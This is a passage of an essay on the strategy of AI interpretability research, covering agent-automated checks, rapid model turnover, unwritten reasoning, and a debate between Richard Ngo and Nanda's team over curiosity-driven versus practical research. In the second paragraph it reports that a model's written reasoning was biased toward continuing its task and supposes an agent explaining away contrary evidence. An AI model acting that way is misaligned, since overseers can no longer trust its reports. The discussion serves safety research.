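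Deciding which tests are worth passing is harder, and METR's results suggest that models are still poor at it. With fast agents, SAE researchers could have improved how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations in much less time, without learning any sooner that reconstruction accuracy was the wrong measure.

People also need to trust the agents that do the checking. Mythos 5's written reasoning was biased towards continuing its task, and an agent with a similar bias might explain away evidence against its own theory of a network. Researchers can reduce this risk by using tests that a simple program can score. When results depend on an agent's judgement, researchers still need to check a sample themselves, and they can read only a limited number of reports a day.

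Real use may be the slowest check. People come to trust an audit method when its predictions about models hold up after release. That takes months of ordinary use, which agents can't speed up.

### The object of study keeps changing

The human heart works the same way now as it did in 1979, so a cardiologist can build on a discovery made then, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Interpretability researchers have had to move from image classifiers to language models, then to mixture-of-experts models and models that reason at length before answering. They usually have to train a new SAE for each model, and they can't assume that an old probe will still work.

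This would matter less if the important findings carried over. Some do. Induction heads, for example, appear in both tiny and large models. Nanda and colleagues suggest giving priority to topics that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs, such as superposition. They also point out that future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. They think detecting deception in such models would be extremely important, but they find the problem hard to study productively now because they are so unsure what the models will look like.

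If AI research goes twice as fast, researchers will have less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives. If understanding a model takes a year and developers replace it after six months, researchers will finish explaining each model only after people have stopped using it. Agents could solve this problem if they automatically repeated the whole analysis on each new model. That would help safety more than a complete account of one old model.

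Reasoning that models don't write down makes interpretability more urgent, as Lindsey argues. But it may also make interpretability harder, because researchers often use a model's written reasoning to get ideas about what it is doing and to check a tool's output. If a tool indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, and the model has written "this looks like a test", the two pieces of evidence agree. Without written reasoning, researchers need slower checks, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the tool's output changes as expected.

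### Can researchers plan a breakthrough?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now choose research that is likely to be useful soon, which seems sensible if time is short. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this reasoning in a comment on DeepMind's announcement. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can almost never predict how the most important ones will be used. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. If he had considered only plans he expected to work within ten years, he might never have tried. Ngo feared that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and no longer aimed at the kind of understanding that could solve alignment.

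Nanda and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that basic research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway because many of them enjoy it most. So they think the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. They also suspect that knowing which ideas deserve persistence is harder than persisting, since many months of work on a difficult idea may eventually succeed or may be wasted. They therefore limit the time spent on exploration, usually to two weeks, though they accept that some subjects need longer.

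Others in the discussion replied to Ngo that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risks from AI without solving alignment. One commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI that people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aim aside when it turned to large networks and measurable scores.

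Ngo is right that nobody could have planned the greatest discoveries by starting from their uses. He is less convincing when he suggests that practical aims lead researchers away from deep discoveries. Carnot wanted to know how much work a steam engine could get from heat, and his answer became one of the foundations of physics. Practical work on a model's hidden reasoning could lead to a general theory in the same way, as long as researchers have time to follow up unexpected results. A two-week check could easily end that follow-up too early, though Nanda and colleagues let researchers decide to continue.

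The case for curiosity-driven research also depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. If that happens in 2028, a breakthrough made next year would have only about a year to become a dependable tool, so research that starts close to a practical use has the best chance of helping. If it happens in 2050, a discovery made today could take 24 years to become useful, the median in medicine, and still be just in time.
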